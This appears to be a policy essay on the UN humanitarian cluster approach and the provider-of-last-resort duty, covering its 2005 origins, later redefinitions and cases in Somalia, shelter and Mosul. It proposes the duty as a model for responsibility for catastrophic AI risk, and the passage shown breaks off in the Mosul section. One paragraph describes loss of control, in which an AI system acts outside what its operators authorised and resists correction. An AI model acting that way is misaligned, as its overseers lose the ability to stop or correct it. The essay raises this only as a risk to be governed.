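# The humanitarian cluster approach and the provider of last resort as a model for responsibility for catastrophic AI risk

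## Why the United Nations gave each relief sector a lead agency in 2005

Under the cluster approach, UN agencies, the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) divide up international relief after wars and natural disasters. A cluster is the group of organisations working in one sector, such as health or shelter. Each cluster has a lead agency, which answers for the whole sector's response, not only its own programmes. Most lead agencies are also the provider of last resort in their sector. If there is a critical gap, meaning an urgent need that the organisations present are not meeting, the lead must make sure somebody fills it. This duty is residual, meaning that a named body is responsible for whatever those with the first responsibility have left undone. In relief work, the duty depends on access, security and available funding.

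The heads of the main relief organisations agreed on the first lead agencies on 12 September 2005. They met as the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), the forum of UN agencies, Red Cross and Red Crescent bodies and NGO networks that coordinates international relief. The new leads were meant to close a gap that had existed since about the time the committee was created, thirteen years earlier.

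### Relief before the clusters

The UN General Assembly set out the rules of the older system in *Strengthening of the coordination of humanitarian emergency assistance of the United Nations*, usually known as resolution 46/182, which it adopted without a vote on 19 December 1991. The UN's Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) traces the resolution to the Gulf War, when UN agencies failed to coordinate their help for displaced people and duplicated one another's work.

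In the resolution, the Assembly gave the affected state the primary role in starting, organising, coordinating and carrying out relief on its territory, because each state is responsible for looking after the victims of emergencies there. Outside help should come with the state's consent and, in principle, at its request. To coordinate that help, the Assembly created the senior post of Emergency Relief Coordinator. The coordinator would process governments' requests for help, keep an overview of all emergencies, organise joint assessments of need, negotiate access and chair the IASC. All operational UN organisations would take part in the IASC, while the Red Cross bodies and the International Organization for Migration (IOM) would have standing invitations and NGOs could attend when invited. In each country, the UN's resident coordinator would normally coordinate relief.

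By 2005, a Humanitarian Coordinator, the senior UN official for relief in a country, led the international response in 21 countries. In nearly all of them, the resident coordinator held this post as a second title. None of these coordinators could give an agency orders. The UN General Assembly had told the Emergency Relief Coordinator to work with the agencies "in full respect of their mandates". The *Humanitarian Response Review* (Adinolfi, Bassiouni and colleagues, 2005) concluded that the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC) had limited authority because it decided by consensus and its decisions bound nobody. It found the same problem in the country teams, whose members mostly went back to their own headquarters for a final decision.

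The Assembly had also not made any agency answerable for a sector, but some agencies led by custom. The World Food Programme (WFP) led on food aid, and the UN children's fund, UNICEF, traditionally led on water and sanitation, though Adinolfi and colleagues found a widespread view that UNICEF had not always fulfilled this role. They found no agency clearly responsible for camp management.

Internally displaced people suffered most from the lack of a responsible agency. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, has a mandate to protect refugees, who have crossed a border. No agency had a matching mandate for internally displaced people, who may have fled the same violence but were still inside their own country, sometimes under the government that had caused them to flee. Instead, agencies followed the "collaborative approach", in which the Emergency Relief Coordinator and the Humanitarian Coordinators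 led and each agency contributed what it was willing to. Adinolfi and colleagues wrote that this approach depended on goodwill and relied too heavily on the individual coordinator's skill. They named the absence of operational accountability and leadership as the major weakness in recent responses to internal displacement.

UNHCR worked with internally displaced people in some countries, but nobody could predict which ones. An evaluation of UNHCR's decisions found that in several cases it gave the same criteria as grounds for staying out of one situation and for entering another, according to *Talk Back* (2005), the newsletter of the International Council of Voluntary Agencies (ICVA), an NGO network with a place on the IASC.

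### Darfur, the tsunami and the review

This weakness became a reason for reform in Darfur, in western Sudan, where Jan Egeland, then Emergency Relief Coordinator, saw most aid agencies arrive late, with too few staff and an inadequate response. By November 2004, according to ICVA, he was looking for a centralised mechanism, and he commissioned an independent review of what the whole system could do. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004 gave the reviewers a second large case, with different problems. More tents would not have resolved the long dispute over shelter in the Indonesian province of Aceh, where the hard questions were who would build which type of house, where and when, and who held rights to the land.

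Four consultants did the work between February and June 2005. Costanza Adinolfi had run the European Commission's humanitarian aid department. David Bassiouni had been the first Humanitarian Coordinator, in Somalia. Halvor Fossum Lauritzsen came from the Norwegian Red Cross, and Howard Roy Williams had directed the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance. They sent questionnaires to relief organisations and donors, held interviews and seminars, and read existing evaluations, mainly on Sudan, Chad, Afghanistan, Indonesia and the drought in southern Africa. They concentrated on the first phase of a crisis, up to 18 months.

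Their evidence has limits, most of which they stated themselves. They had a fairly good picture of the UN agencies but an incomplete one of NGOs and of the Red Cross and Red Crescent. They left out local and national capacity, the military and private firms, and they learned aid recipients' views only second-hand. ICVA added that few international NGOs had answered the questionnaire and one important NGO family had refused to take part.

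Much of the data was also self-reported, and the answers were inconsistent. Of the organisations that replied, 96% had an emergency team and 75% thought they recruited fast enough for emergencies, yet the consultants found that staffing was one of the most serious weaknesses. In water and sanitation, about 60% reported an emergency capacity, but only about 40% took part in actual emergencies, and some of those reporting a capacity had only one or two water tanks in stock. Some 68% said they provided protection, meaning work to secure people's rights and physical safety, but few employed a full-time protection officer apart from agencies with a mandate for it, such as UNHCR, UNICEF and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Only 29% of organisations worked in camp management and 32% in shelter, and only a few of the largest had stocks of family tents and kitchen sets.

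Some sectors were stronger than others. Health worked acceptably, although trained staff were slow to arrive, and search and rescue had enough teams. Food aid reached many people, but so few organisations delivered it that the consultants called the sector fragile. They judged that a lack of actual capacity was one of the main causes of the disappointing response in Darfur. Naming a lead agency does not by itself add capacity, such as water engineers or tents.

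Adinolfi and colleagues made 36 main recommendations. In two of them, they urged the IASC to assign lead organisations by sector, giving priority to the protection and care of internally displaced people, and to develop clusters in all priority sectors. They also called for benchmarks to measure the first three months of a response, better selection and training of Humanitarian Coordinators, and more money for preparedness, including a larger central emergency fund. To address the root of the authority problem, they asked the IASC's members to be bound by its decisions in situations agreed in advance.

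Egeland took up the lead agencies first. ICVA complained that he had settled on them before the review was final, and the dates lend this some support, since the IASC's working group started the process on 12 July and the review came out in August. IASC's *Humanitarian Response Review* (2006), a follow-up table from January 2006, lists the sector leads as endorsed. The agencies had accepted named responsibilities, but the proposal for binding decisions was still outstanding, so the committee could not compel them. UNHCR commented that binding decisions were a good idea but needed more discussion.

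### The leads agreed on 12 September 2005

Nine working groups, one for each sector, met between mid-July and the end of August and proposed the leads. The agency heads adopted the proposals at a meeting in New York.

| Cluster | What the review had recommended | Lead agreed on 12 September 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Extend UNHCR's role from refugees to internally displaced people | UNHCR, for conflict displacement |
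| Camp coordination and management | UNHCR in complex emergencies; a separate choice after each natural disaster | UNHCR, for conflict displacement |
| Emergency shelter | Common standards, through a working group on camps | UNHCR, for conflict displacement |
| Water and sanitation | Strengthen the traditional lead or choose another urgently | UNICEF |
| Health | Name a lead | World Health Organization (WHO) |
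| Nutrition | A working group on food, nutrition and livelihoods | UNICEF |
| Logistics | A lead to report on relief stocks | WFP |
| Telecommunications | Treated as part of logistics | OCHA overall; UNICEF for data; WFP for security communications |
| Early recovery | Not a separate sector in the review | UN Development Programme (UNDP) |

Food aid stayed with WFP and refugees stayed with UNHCR, both outside the new scheme.

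IASC's *Synthesis Report on Cluster Working Groups* (2005) lists the conditions the agencies had attached to their roles. UNHCR agreed to lead its three sectors in conflicts, but in natural disasters only if they struck during a conflict. It also reserved the right to stay out where its presence might undermine the right to asylum, since a government could turn refugees away on the ground that UNHCR was protecting people in their home country. It would then propose another agency to the coordinator. WFP would help other lead agencies with transport if they paid the full cost. No single agency could take on the whole telecommunications sector, so the table names three.

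UNHCR's first condition left a gap because, nine months after the tsunami, no agency had agreed to lead on shelter, camps or protection after a natural disaster in a country at peace. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies and IOM were still considering shelter and camps.

Under the outcome statement of the IASC (2005), the lead agency in a given country is accountable to the Humanitarian Coordinator, who can call on it for support and who in turn answers to the Emergency Relief Coordinator. For its global work, such as building up stocks and trained staff before a crisis, the lead answers directly to the Emergency Relief Coordinator as chair of the IASC. The other organisations in a cluster are obliged to one another to keep their commitments. The lead need not do all the work, but it is responsible for making sure it gets done, and it acts as provider of last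 resort. The Logistics Cluster's *Humanitarian Response Architecture*, an undated guide for field staff, describes the same two lines of accountability.

On paper, naming lead agencies was a real change, because a Humanitarian Coordinator with no shelter for displaced families now knew which agency to call. Accountability was weaker above the lead agencies. Each agency has its own governing board, and the heads of agency acknowledged in September 2005 that those boards still had to approve the arrangement. The Emergency Relief Coordinator chaired a committee that included the lead agencies, but the September statement gave the Emergency Relief Coordinator no power to penalize a lead that failed.

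Support was also weaker outside the UN than inside it. In the IASC (2005) draft circulated on 8 September, the non-UN members "fully supported" the plan, and everyone recognised that it "will" substantially improve relief. Four days later, the text described the support as general rather than full, and said "could" instead of "will". The Red Cross bodies and the other standing invitees only noted which agency would lead each sector. The members planned to begin in 2006 with two or three major new emergencies, each affecting up to 500,000 people, and to review the results after two years.

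### What the NGOs doubted

Three weeks later, ICVA devoted a special issue of its newsletter to the reforms. Its editors welcomed a UN agency's first firm commitment to people displaced by conflict inside their own country, but much of the rest worried them.

The editors objected first to how the decision was made. The UN agencies had divided the sectors among themselves, leaving other organisations to join in or watch. But the editors argued that most people who deliver aid in the field work for NGOs, which are voluntary bodies and do not take instructions from a UN lead. They gave no figure, and the review could not have supplied one because it had failed to map the NGOs. If they were right, a lead agency would answer for a sector in which it controlled only a small part of the resources. The editors also feared a new layer of meetings, and UNHCR recorded that all IASC participants, not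 only the NGOs, were concerned about "bureaucratization".

The editors raised sharper questions about UNHCR's role as provider of last resort. Nobody had defined how bad a situation must become before UNHCR steps in. Other agencies may also do less if they can rely on UNHCR, leaving it routinely "to pick up the pieces". The editors wanted those agencies to answer for their own shortfalls too. They also noted that no agency can prevent some failures, because governments and armed groups control access to displaced people.

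ICVA's biggest question was who would hold UNHCR to account if it failed. Coordinators had faced few or no consequences for failing displaced people in the past. The IASC could reproach UNHCR, but that would do little for people in the camps. The General Assembly could act in theory, but many of its member states would have contributed to the failure. ICVA spoke for organisations with an interest in how much power the UN agencies gained, and that interest influenced its complaints about procedure. It does not weaken this objection, and the September statement contained no answer to it.

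### The same question for artificial intelligence

A similar problem of responsibility arises with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that such a system causes or enables harm on a very large scale, either through misuse, when people use it for destructive ends, or through loss of control, when it acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Developers, operators and governments are each arguably the first who should prevent or respond to such harm. In humanitarian relief, the members of the IASC at least named an agency for each sector to act if those first responsible did not. For frontier AI, the question of who must act when everyone with a first responsibility has failed to do so still has to be asked.

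## What the provider-of-last-resort duty says

The lead agencies accepted the duty in September 2005, before anyone had defined it. The IASC defined it over the next six years in a few short papers for field staff. The papers are agreed guidance, not treaties or contracts.

### From a concept note to a definition

On 11 July 2005, OCHA circulated a draft, the IASC's *Developing Cluster Responsibilities and Accountability* (2005), for a working group that met the next day. OCHA already wanted the cluster lead to organise a sector's work without doing all of it, and gave it five tasks in an emergency: planning, finding partners, setting standards, monitoring and advocacy. The tasks did not include delivering relief, and the draft did not use the phrase "provider of last resort". The phrase appeared two months later in the agency heads' statement, under which the lead might have to deliver relief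 itself if organising failed.

The IASC's *Guidance Note on Using the Cluster Approach to Strengthen Humanitarian Response* (2006) gave the first full definition of the duty. Cluster leads commit to "do their utmost to ensure an adequate and appropriate response". When there is a critical gap, the lead must call on all relevant partners to fill it. If that fails, then "depending on the urgency" the lead "may need to commit itself to filling the gap". This wording is soft, since leads promise only their "utmost" effort rather than a result, and "may need to" lets them judge when to step in. An annex of model terms of reference is firmer, making leads responsible for acting as provider of last resort, but it limits that responsibility to meeting "agreed priority needs".

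The next paper, the IASC's *Operational Guidance on Designating Sector/Cluster Leads in Major New Emergencies* (23 May 2007), makes the lead an agency rather than a person, so the agency's country director is ultimately responsible for the duty in each country. Any IASC member may lead, whether or not it belongs to the UN. Country teams may add to the model terms of reference but may not cut them.

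On 20 June 2008, the committee's working group endorsed the IASC's *Operational Guidance on the Concept of 'Provider of Last Resort'*. The guidance repeated the 2006 passage and added six clarifications. Under the most important one, the lead "must be ready to ensure the provision of services required to fill critical gaps" that the cluster has identified, depending on access, security and funding. "Must" is stronger than the 2006 passage's "may need to", but the lead only has to ensure the service is provided, so it can comply by paying someone else. The 2006 passage also stayed in force, so the document contained two wordings of the duty, one stronger than the other.

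### What changed in December 2011

The agency heads reconsidered the cluster approach after the large disasters of 2010 and 2011. In the IASC's *Transformative Agenda Chapeau Compendium of Actions* (2012), they complained that the approach had become "overly process-driven" and that in some places people thought it could undermine relief. They wanted clusters to return to analysing gaps and getting results, and they revised the definition of the provider-of-last-resort duty at the same time.

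A footnote in the IASC's *Reference Module for Cluster Coordination at the Country Level* (2012) adds a second test for the gap to the 2008 sentence. The cluster must still have identified the gap, but the gap must now also be "reflected in the HC-led HCT Strategic Response Plan". The HC is the Humanitarian Coordinator, who leads the Humanitarian Country Team (HCT), the group of agency and NGO heads in each country. The three enabling conditions and the words "must be ready to ensure" did not change.

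On a plain reading, a gap must appear in the response plan before the duty applies. A gap that the cluster has identified but the plan leaves out fails the second test. UNICEF took much the same view in its *Cluster Coordination Guidance for Country Offices* (2015), where it accepts the duty for priority gaps within the context of the cluster's response plan.

The change is smaller than it looks, for two reasons. The 2006 phrase "agreed priority needs" already implied that somebody had to agree on the need first. The word "reflected" is also vague. A plan can include water for everyone in a camp without foreseeing that a supplier will pull out in March. The wording leaves open whether the plan must include that shortfall or only the need for water.

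Who writes the plan matters more. Under the 2008 wording, a cluster full of other organisations could bring a gap to the lead agency. Since 2011 the country team, which includes the lead agency's country director, has also had to accept the gap. There are decent reasons for this, since a shared plan ranks needs across all sectors and protects the lead from open-ended demands. But requiring the team's acceptance also gives the agency that may have to act a say in whether its duty begins, and a gap can open much faster than a country team revises a plan.

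The plan requirement then spread into the agencies' manuals. In July 2015 the IASC revised its module as the *Reference Module for Cluster Coordination at Country Level* (2015), which it counts among the protocols of the 2011 reforms. UNICEF took the requirement from a 2014 draft of that module for its own guide. The Logistics Cluster also uses the requirement, under the plan's later name, the Humanitarian Response Plan, and places the "utmost" of 2006 right beside it. Fratta's later manual for UNICEF's offices, *UNICEF Country Office Guide on Cluster Lead Agency Accountabilities and Humanitarian Coordination*, includes the plan requirement but quotes the softer 2006 passage to explain the duty, so a country director could correctly quote either wording.

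### The duty as a sequence of steps

Put together, the texts give this procedure:

1. The cluster identifies a critical gap and, since 2011, the country team includes it in the response plan.
2. The lead calls on all relevant partners to fill the gap.
3. If they do not, and access, security and funding allow, the lead ensures that the service reaches people.
4. If one of those conditions is missing, the lead keeps pressing the authorities, the coordinator and donors, and explains to everyone concerned what stands in the way.

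The whole procedure is secondary to the affected state's own duty, as the IASC repeated in 2008. UNICEF therefore told its offices to approach both the government and other partners before the last-resort duty begins.

The duty also depends on a cluster being formally activated. Under the 2012 module, the coordinator and the country team propose which clusters a crisis needs, and the agency heads approve them. They should do so only where national and existing arrangements cannot cope, and the country team should review the need for each cluster every six months. UNICEF often helps coordinate water or education without an activated cluster, and Fratta notes that it then has no formal last-resort duty.

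In the third step, the lead has a wide choice of means. Fratta gives six examples:

- giving partners extra money
- moving UNICEF's own resources to the gap
- delivering the service directly
- pressing for a joint plan to expand the response
- pressing donors, or UNICEF itself, for funds
- persuading other organisations to deliver

Half of these commit UNICEF's money or staff, and the other half are forms of persuasion. An office could therefore report that it had acted as provider of last resort when it had only asked others to help, which the second step already required.

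Fratta calls the responsibility "automatic" but says a cluster coordinator may have to request UNICEF's intervention. That request is awkward because the coordinator works for UNICEF, or is on loan to it, and reports to the country director or a delegate, while UNICEF expects coordinators to act neutrally on behalf of all partners.

UNICEF was stricter with itself than the IASC was in other respects. It acknowledged that the duty covers everyone the cluster aims to reach, not only the people in UNICEF's own programmes. It also warned its offices that other agencies would demand that it perform. An office that cannot fill a gap must explain the constraints, as the IASC requires, and also "justify why it is not performing".

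### Protection, early recovery, camps and shared leads

The duty is simple to assign for water because one agency leads the sector. Other clusters cover work that runs through every sector, and in 2006 the IASC said only that the duty should apply to them "in a differentiated manner". That wording was too vague to be much use to a country director until the IASC made the rules usable in 2008.

If a camp has no water, UNICEF is still the provider of last resort, and if it has no clinic, WHO is, even though another agency coordinates the camp. The same rule applies to protection and early recovery, whose leads have broad remits but do not take over the specialist leads' duties.

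UNHCR leads the protection cluster as a whole, but focal point agencies carry the last-resort duty in their own specialties, as agreed by the protection cluster in each country. At the global level, the UN Mine Action Service covers mines, UN-Habitat covers housing, land and property, and UNICEF covers child protection. UNICEF and the UN Population Fund share responsibility for gender-based violence, and UNDP and the UN human rights office share responsibility for the rule of law.

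Early recovery means the first steps from relief back to normal life and development. The lead of the early recovery cluster may carry the duty for the entire cluster or specify which agency carries it for each part. Many countries would have no such lead, because the IASC recommended that each of the other clusters name a contact person for early recovery instead of forming a separate cluster.

Agencies that lead a cluster together must define who is responsible for what. The IASC added in 2012 that sharing leadership does not release the designated lead from the last-resort duty. It also accepted that some NGOs might be unable to take on the duty, and the Red Cross federation had refused it from the start. Fratta distinguishes co-lead agencies from co-coordinators. A co-lead agency and its partner are equally accountable to the Humanitarian Coordinator, and their written agreement should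 state how they share the last-resort duty, if they do. A co-coordinator, ideally a local organisation, helps run the cluster but has no last-resort duty.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical camp, 40,000 displaced people each need 15 litres of water a day, or 600,000 litres in all. Partners in the water cluster supply 390,000 litres, which would give each person 9.75 litres if shared evenly. The missing 210,000 litres would fully supply 14,000 people. The cluster has identified the gap as critical, the country team has put it in the plan, and UNICEF, as cluster lead, has asked the government and every partner to fill it, but none of them can.

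If a donor offers money and the road is open and safe, UNICEF must ensure that the water arrives. It may pay an NGO in the camp to bring in tankers, or it may run them itself. The camp then gets its 600,000 litres, including 210,000 that it would not have received without the duty.

If the road is open but no donor pays, the lead "cannot be expected to implement these activities", in the IASC's words, though it must keep looking for money with the coordinator and donors. The camp still gets 390,000 litres. It is unclear whether the lead's own money counts as available funds. The IASC wrote of funds that are not "forthcoming", which suggests new money from donors, whereas Fratta includes moving UNICEF's own resources. If the UNICEF office has money left in another budget, it could argue either way.

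Funding is available, but an armed group blocks the only road. UNICEF, the country team and the coordinator all try to negotiate and fail. The camp gets 390,000 litres, and UNICEF must keep trying and explain the obstacle.

Without the money or the road, people in the camp receive the same help as they would with no provider of last resort, and UNICEF has still complied with its duty. The only difference is that UNICEF must keep asking on their behalf and explain the failure.

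Like a lack of access, the 2011 change in wording can keep the duty from applying. Suppose the country team had planned for 26,000 people and another 14,000 arrived a month later. The partners' 390,000 litres would still meet the plan in full. Under the 2008 wording, the cluster could identify the newcomers' unmet needs as a gap, and the duty would apply if money and access allowed. Under a strict reading of the 2011 wording, the country team would first have to amend the plan.

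### The dispute over the conditions

The IASC defended the duty in 2006 by arguing that without it "the element of predictability is lost". A coordinator who is short of 210,000 litres of water needs to know which agency has to respond, and a chair who only convenes meetings is of little use. The IASC defended the conditions by arguing that access, security and funding limit any humanitarian work. Wording the duty differently would not remove those limits, so an agency that promised water regardless would be making a promise it could not keep.

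Critics reply that the conditions remove the duty when people need it most. This objection is stronger than it may seem, because partners often leave a gap for the same three reasons that excuse the lead: their money ran out, the road closed or the area became too dangerous. If these problems stopped every partner, they will often stop the lead too, without the lead breaching its duty.

The duty is therefore strongest for gaps with other causes, such as when nobody noticed the need, nobody had the right specialists, or each agency assumed that another would go. Camp management was such a gap before 2005. The IASC's claim about predictability is fair for these gaps but much weaker for a besieged town, where the coordinator can predict who will respond to a request but not whether any water will arrive.

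The critics' strongest argument concerns funding. A lead agency cannot control an armed group, but it raises and holds money and chooses where to spend it. By listing funding alongside access and security, the IASC excused lead agencies for shortages they may have partly caused. In its 2006 and 2008 guidance, the IASC also gave nobody the job of checking whether a condition had really failed. The lead explains the constraint, and others can accept the explanation or complain to the coordinator. How much this matters depends on why gaps open in actual crises, which can't be determined from the texts.

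### Seven parts of a residual duty

The water example also gives a way to check any residual duty. For the missing 210,000 litres to arrive, the duty has to fall on a particular agency, because otherwise each can wait for the others. That agency has to know which people and services the duty covers, and it needs a clear sign that its turn has come. It also needs tankers, engineers, money and access to the camp. Somebody must be able to hold it accountable if it does nothing. Without that accountability, it might still deliver the water, but people would be relying on its goodwill, as displaced people had to before 2005.

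| Part | What it requires | What the IASC's texts supplied by 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Named holder | One body that knows the duty is its own | Yes: an agency for each cluster, and its director in each country; less certain where agencies share the lead |
| Defined scope | Limits on the people and services covered | Partly: one sector in one country with an active cluster, but no measure of "critical" |
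| Trigger | A test for when the duty begins | Partly: the cluster identifies the gap, partners fail to fill it and, since 2011, the plan reflects it; no deadline |
| Capability | Staff, skills and equipment | Partly: leads must build stocks and rosters, but no minimum is set |
| Money | Funds the holder can draw on | No: funding is a condition, with help to raise it |
| Access | A safe way to reach people | No: access and security are conditions, with a duty to keep negotiating |
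| Answerability | Someone who can judge and correct a failure | Partly: the coordinator can seek another lead but cannot impose a penalty |

The IASC left ICVA's 2005 question about scope open, since it gave no figure for a critical gap in 2006 or 2008. In the example, 9.75 litres each might count as critical in one country and as poor in another. The trigger is also vague, because "depending on the urgency" sets no limit on how many hours or days a lead can keep asking partners before it must act.

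The IASC also took steps to make lead agencies capable of meeting the duty. OCHA's concept note had advised choosing agencies with strong technical expertise and the capacity to help in all crises. In March 2006 the IASC launched an appeal for $39 million to build up global capacity where it had been lacking. But global capacity does not guarantee capacity in a particular country. UNICEF told offices with no programme in a sector to consider seriously whether they could coordinate it, and allowed them to propose another lead.

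It is less clear what leads are accountable for. In one part of its 2006 note, the IASC made them accountable to the coordinator for tasks including last-resort provision. In another, it described their accountability as covering coordination, preparedness and planning, "to the extent possible", and did not mention filling gaps. It also said that leads are not accountable for the performance of every partner in the sector. Fratta adds that UNICEF's own policy makes its cluster responsibilities auditable, but an internal audit gives the coordinator no power over the agency.

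If others complain that a lead agency is failing, the coordinator consults the agency and, if necessary, the country team, and may then propose a different arrangement. The coordinator can also ask the Emergency Relief Coordinator to raise the matter with the agency heads. Replacing the lead is the strongest remedy in these texts. In the invented camp, the new lead would face the same shortage of 210,000 litres, and the same three conditions would excuse it.

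## Three cases: Somalia, emergency shelter and Mosul

A lead agency can accept the last-resort duty and not carry it out, refuse it from the start, or accept it and act. Somalia in 2006 and 2007, emergency shelter after natural disasters, and the battle of Mosul in 2016 and 2017 are examples of these outcomes, in that order. Comparing them helps explain how the duty works and what stops it from working. The comparison cannot show how often leads act, because one example of each outcome could be found whether leads usually act or almost never do.

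### Somalia: a duty that nobody carried out

Somalia had been without an effective central government since 1991. Relief organisations managed their work from Nairobi, in Kenya, and relied mainly on Somali staff inside the country. Their joint committee for Somalia first met in February 2006 and, according to the IASC, identified seven clusters with leads and co-leads. The agencies formally adopted the cluster approach that July. But Savage, Wright and Kiragu found in *Real time evaluation of UNHCR's IDP operation in Somalia* (2007) that the clusters did not start work until early 2007, except in the northern port of Bosasso and the breakaway region of Somaliland. Other pilot countries also started late. In its *Interim Self-Assessment of Implementation of the Cluster Approach in the Field*, from late 2006, the IASC blamed the delays partly on a lack of guidance and funding.

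In a letter of 1 September 2006, before most of the clusters were working, several NGOs complained that the UN was passing its last-resort duty on to them in a difficult country without the support they needed, such as start-up money for new operations or long-term help for local NGOs. *Cluster Approach Evaluation* (Stoddard, Harmer and colleagues, 2007) summarises the letter in a footnote but does not list the gaps or agencies the NGOs had in mind. The IASC did not issue its first full definition of the duty until November 2006.

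In December 2006, Ethiopian troops helped Somalia's transitional government drive the Islamic Courts Union out of the capital, Mogadishu, which the Courts had held since June. Fighting resumed on a much larger scale from March to May 2007. Conflict and natural disasters displaced about 400,000 people in 2006 and 2007, of whom some 125,000 had returned to Mogadishu by July 2007.

Savage and colleagues, all UNHCR staff, visited several settlements that month. At Hanana 2, in the south-western town of Baidoa, many of the 930 families had plastic sheeting and jerry cans from UNICEF and UNHCR. Some families had arrived up to four months earlier, but no organisation was providing water or sanitation. At Bonkay, further from the town, nobody had brought any help in three months. The borehole that served the surrounding villages had broken down, and people drank from the muddy waterhole they washed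 in.

UNICEF led the water and sanitation cluster, so it held the last-resort duty for both settlements. Relief workers told the visitors that UNICEF was looking into the problem, but that restoring the town's main water supply had a higher priority. That may have been sensible, but a competing priority is not one of the three enabling conditions. UNICEF could still have argued that the IASC's model terms limit the duty to "agreed priority needs" and that the settlements were not among them.

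Security was a better excuse in the town of Galkayo, where more aid could have put the people who received it in danger. In the Bulo Baley settlement, displaced families paid the equivalent of $4.50 a month for a plot, and the landlords would not let them build latrines. Women reported rapes at the rubbish dump that the families used instead. The families had received no aid because the country team had suspended relief distributions in much of Somalia. Attackers had shot dead four displaced men after one distribution nearby, and looters had raided a WFP warehouse after another attempt to hand out food.

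Insecurity is a weaker explanation for Baidoa. Savage and colleagues were able to visit the settlements there, and they thought some parts of the country were safe enough to move cluster work from Nairobi into the field. UNHCR had only one temporary employee in Baidoa, recruited two months earlier and supervised from Mogadishu. Its country office cited a limited travel budget and the high cost of getting into Somalia. In Puntland, the self-governing region in the north-east, a minister complained that UN staff had to leave every decision to Nairobi.

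Some gaps had no responsible agency. The Humanitarian Coordinator and the country team had decided not to activate the camp coordination cluster, so no cluster lead had a last-resort duty for running the settlements. Savage and colleagues found the reasons for this decision unconvincing, since most of the displaced people were living in camp-like conditions.

Stoddard and colleagues found "huge" unfilled gaps in Somalia. The cluster leads neither covered these gaps from their own budgets nor arranged for others to cover them. They pressed donors for more money and asked more organisations to step in, with mixed success. Their duty as providers of last resort required no more than this when they lacked money or access. No one had settled who decides to invoke the duty, so no one had to judge whether a lead's excuse was valid.

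This evidence has weaknesses. Stoddard and colleagues stayed in Nairobi because they wrongly assumed they could not travel into Somalia, and tried to make up for it with telephone interviews. Savage and colleagues were judging their own employer, UNHCR, which makes their criticism of it more credible than their praise.

The clusters did narrow some gaps. In the south and centre, where UNHCR had previously had no presence, it built a network of more than 30 Somali partners to monitor abuses and track displacement. UNICEF recruited local NGOs when it noticed gaps in water coverage during droughts. The best result was in Bosasso, where agencies already had staff and safe access. There, UNHCR and UN-Habitat negotiated with landowners and other local people, agreed on who would do what, and set up a shelter project that Savage and colleagues wanted copied elsewhere. UNHCR had the same duty in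 Baidoa but only one temporary employee to carry it out.

### Emergency shelter: a convener without the duty

The September 2005 agreement had left shelter after peacetime disasters without a lead. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) had the expertise, and in late 2005 its General Assembly voted, though not unanimously, to offer to lead. According to IFRC's *Evaluation of the shelter role* (2013), members worried about the federation's capacity and the risks to its finances and reputation. Egeland still had to persuade the federation to take the role.

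IFRC and OCHA set the terms in their *Memorandum of Understanding*, signed in September 2006. The federation would be the "convener" of the shelter network. It would coordinate other organisations, build up stocks and trained staff, and expand its own relief capacity. Neither the federation nor its national societies would be responsible for shelter needs that other agencies left unmet. The federation accepted no open-ended obligations, and no accountability beyond its own constitution and policies. According to a footnote in *Global Cluster Leads*, a list of the agencies in charge of each sector, the federation is therefore neither provider of last resort nor accountable to any part of the UN.

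In its workshop slides *Defining shelter* (2016), the IFRC says it stays outside the UN's chain of accountability because the Red Cross and Red Crescent are independent and neutral. It also takes no money from the UN's central emergency fund. Its constitution requires it to act in each country through the national society or with that society's agreement, so a Humanitarian Coordinator who could give the IFRC instructions might ask it to do something the national society had refused.

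In the same clause as its refusal, the federation promises to "do its utmost to ensure an adequate and appropriate response", as far as capacity, resources, access and security allow. The IASC used almost the same words when it defined the last-resort duty two months later. The federation thus accepted the first half of that duty, including its conditions, and rejected only the commitment to fill gaps that partners leave.

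The federation's terms are otherwise clearer than those of the UN leads. It covers tents, insulation, other temporary shelter and related household items. It does not cover transitional or permanent housing, or situations of armed conflict. If the federation decides it cannot coordinate a response, it must tell the Emergency Relief Coordinator at once so that somebody else can take over. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

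The arrangement split the shelter sector between conflicts and natural disasters. In conflicts, UNHCR instructs its own offices to act as provider of last resort for shelter. A family that lost its home to shelling therefore had, at least on paper, an agency to turn to if everyone else failed, but one that lost its home to an earthquake in a country at peace did not.

#### Did shelter fare worse?

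The early evaluation shows little sign of it. Most people Stoddard and colleagues interviewed rated emergency shelter among the best global clusters. They credited it with good technical standards, open dealings with NGOs and useful advice in the field. UNHCR, which had the duty to act as provider of last resort, admitted that it had limited technical expertise when the cluster started, so the agency without that duty in effect provided the technical leadership.

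After the May 2006 earthquake at Yogyakarta in Indonesia, the federation sent a coordination team and the shelter cluster deployed its staff quickly. In Lebanon, where UNHCR handled the shelter response to that summer's war, the cluster's coordinator arrived three weeks after the ceasefire. A war zone is harder to enter than a city after an earthquake, so the difference is only weak evidence about the effect of the duty. The quick deployment in Yogyakarta also did not prevent problems. Relief organisations gave people roofs and expected them to build the rest, and large-scale logging followed, which further destabilised the slopes.

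These findings are about coordination. Stoddard and colleagues did not interview people who received aid or count families left without shelter, and they studied the sudden disasters from a distance, with little help from people in the field. They also had not found a cluster lead in any sector that had yet carried out the last-resort duty, so they were comparing a cluster that lacked the duty with others that had never used it. Their evidence suggests that an organisation can coordinate well without accepting the duty, but it is unknown whether more families would have had shelter if the federation had accepted it.

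The split between conflicts and disasters ended in February 2026, when IOM and the federation became joint leaders of a merged cluster for shelter, land and site coordination. In its launch announcement, IFRC (2026) states that the two will share responsibility for global coordination in both settings, and that the Norwegian Refugee Council, an NGO, will keep leading on housing, land and property. The announcement does not mention a provider of last resort. Under the IASC's 2012 rule, a designated lead keeps that duty even when it shares leadership, which suggests that IOM has it. But the federation won an exemption in 2006, and IFRC does not say whether the exemption still applies, or whether it now extends to conflicts, where UNHCR used to have the duty. A press announcement would not normally include such terms, so the omission does not mean that the duty has lapsed.

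### Mosul: WHO acts as provider of last resort

In October 2016, Iraqi forces and a US-led coalition set out to retake the city of Mosul from the armed group Islamic State. The law of war required the parties to the fighting to collect and treat the wounded, including civilians, and relief planners at first left that work to the government side. More than 940,000 civilians fled during the battle, which lasted until July 2017. In the first months, there was little surgical care near the fighting, and wounded people had to travel about 90 kilometres to Erbil.

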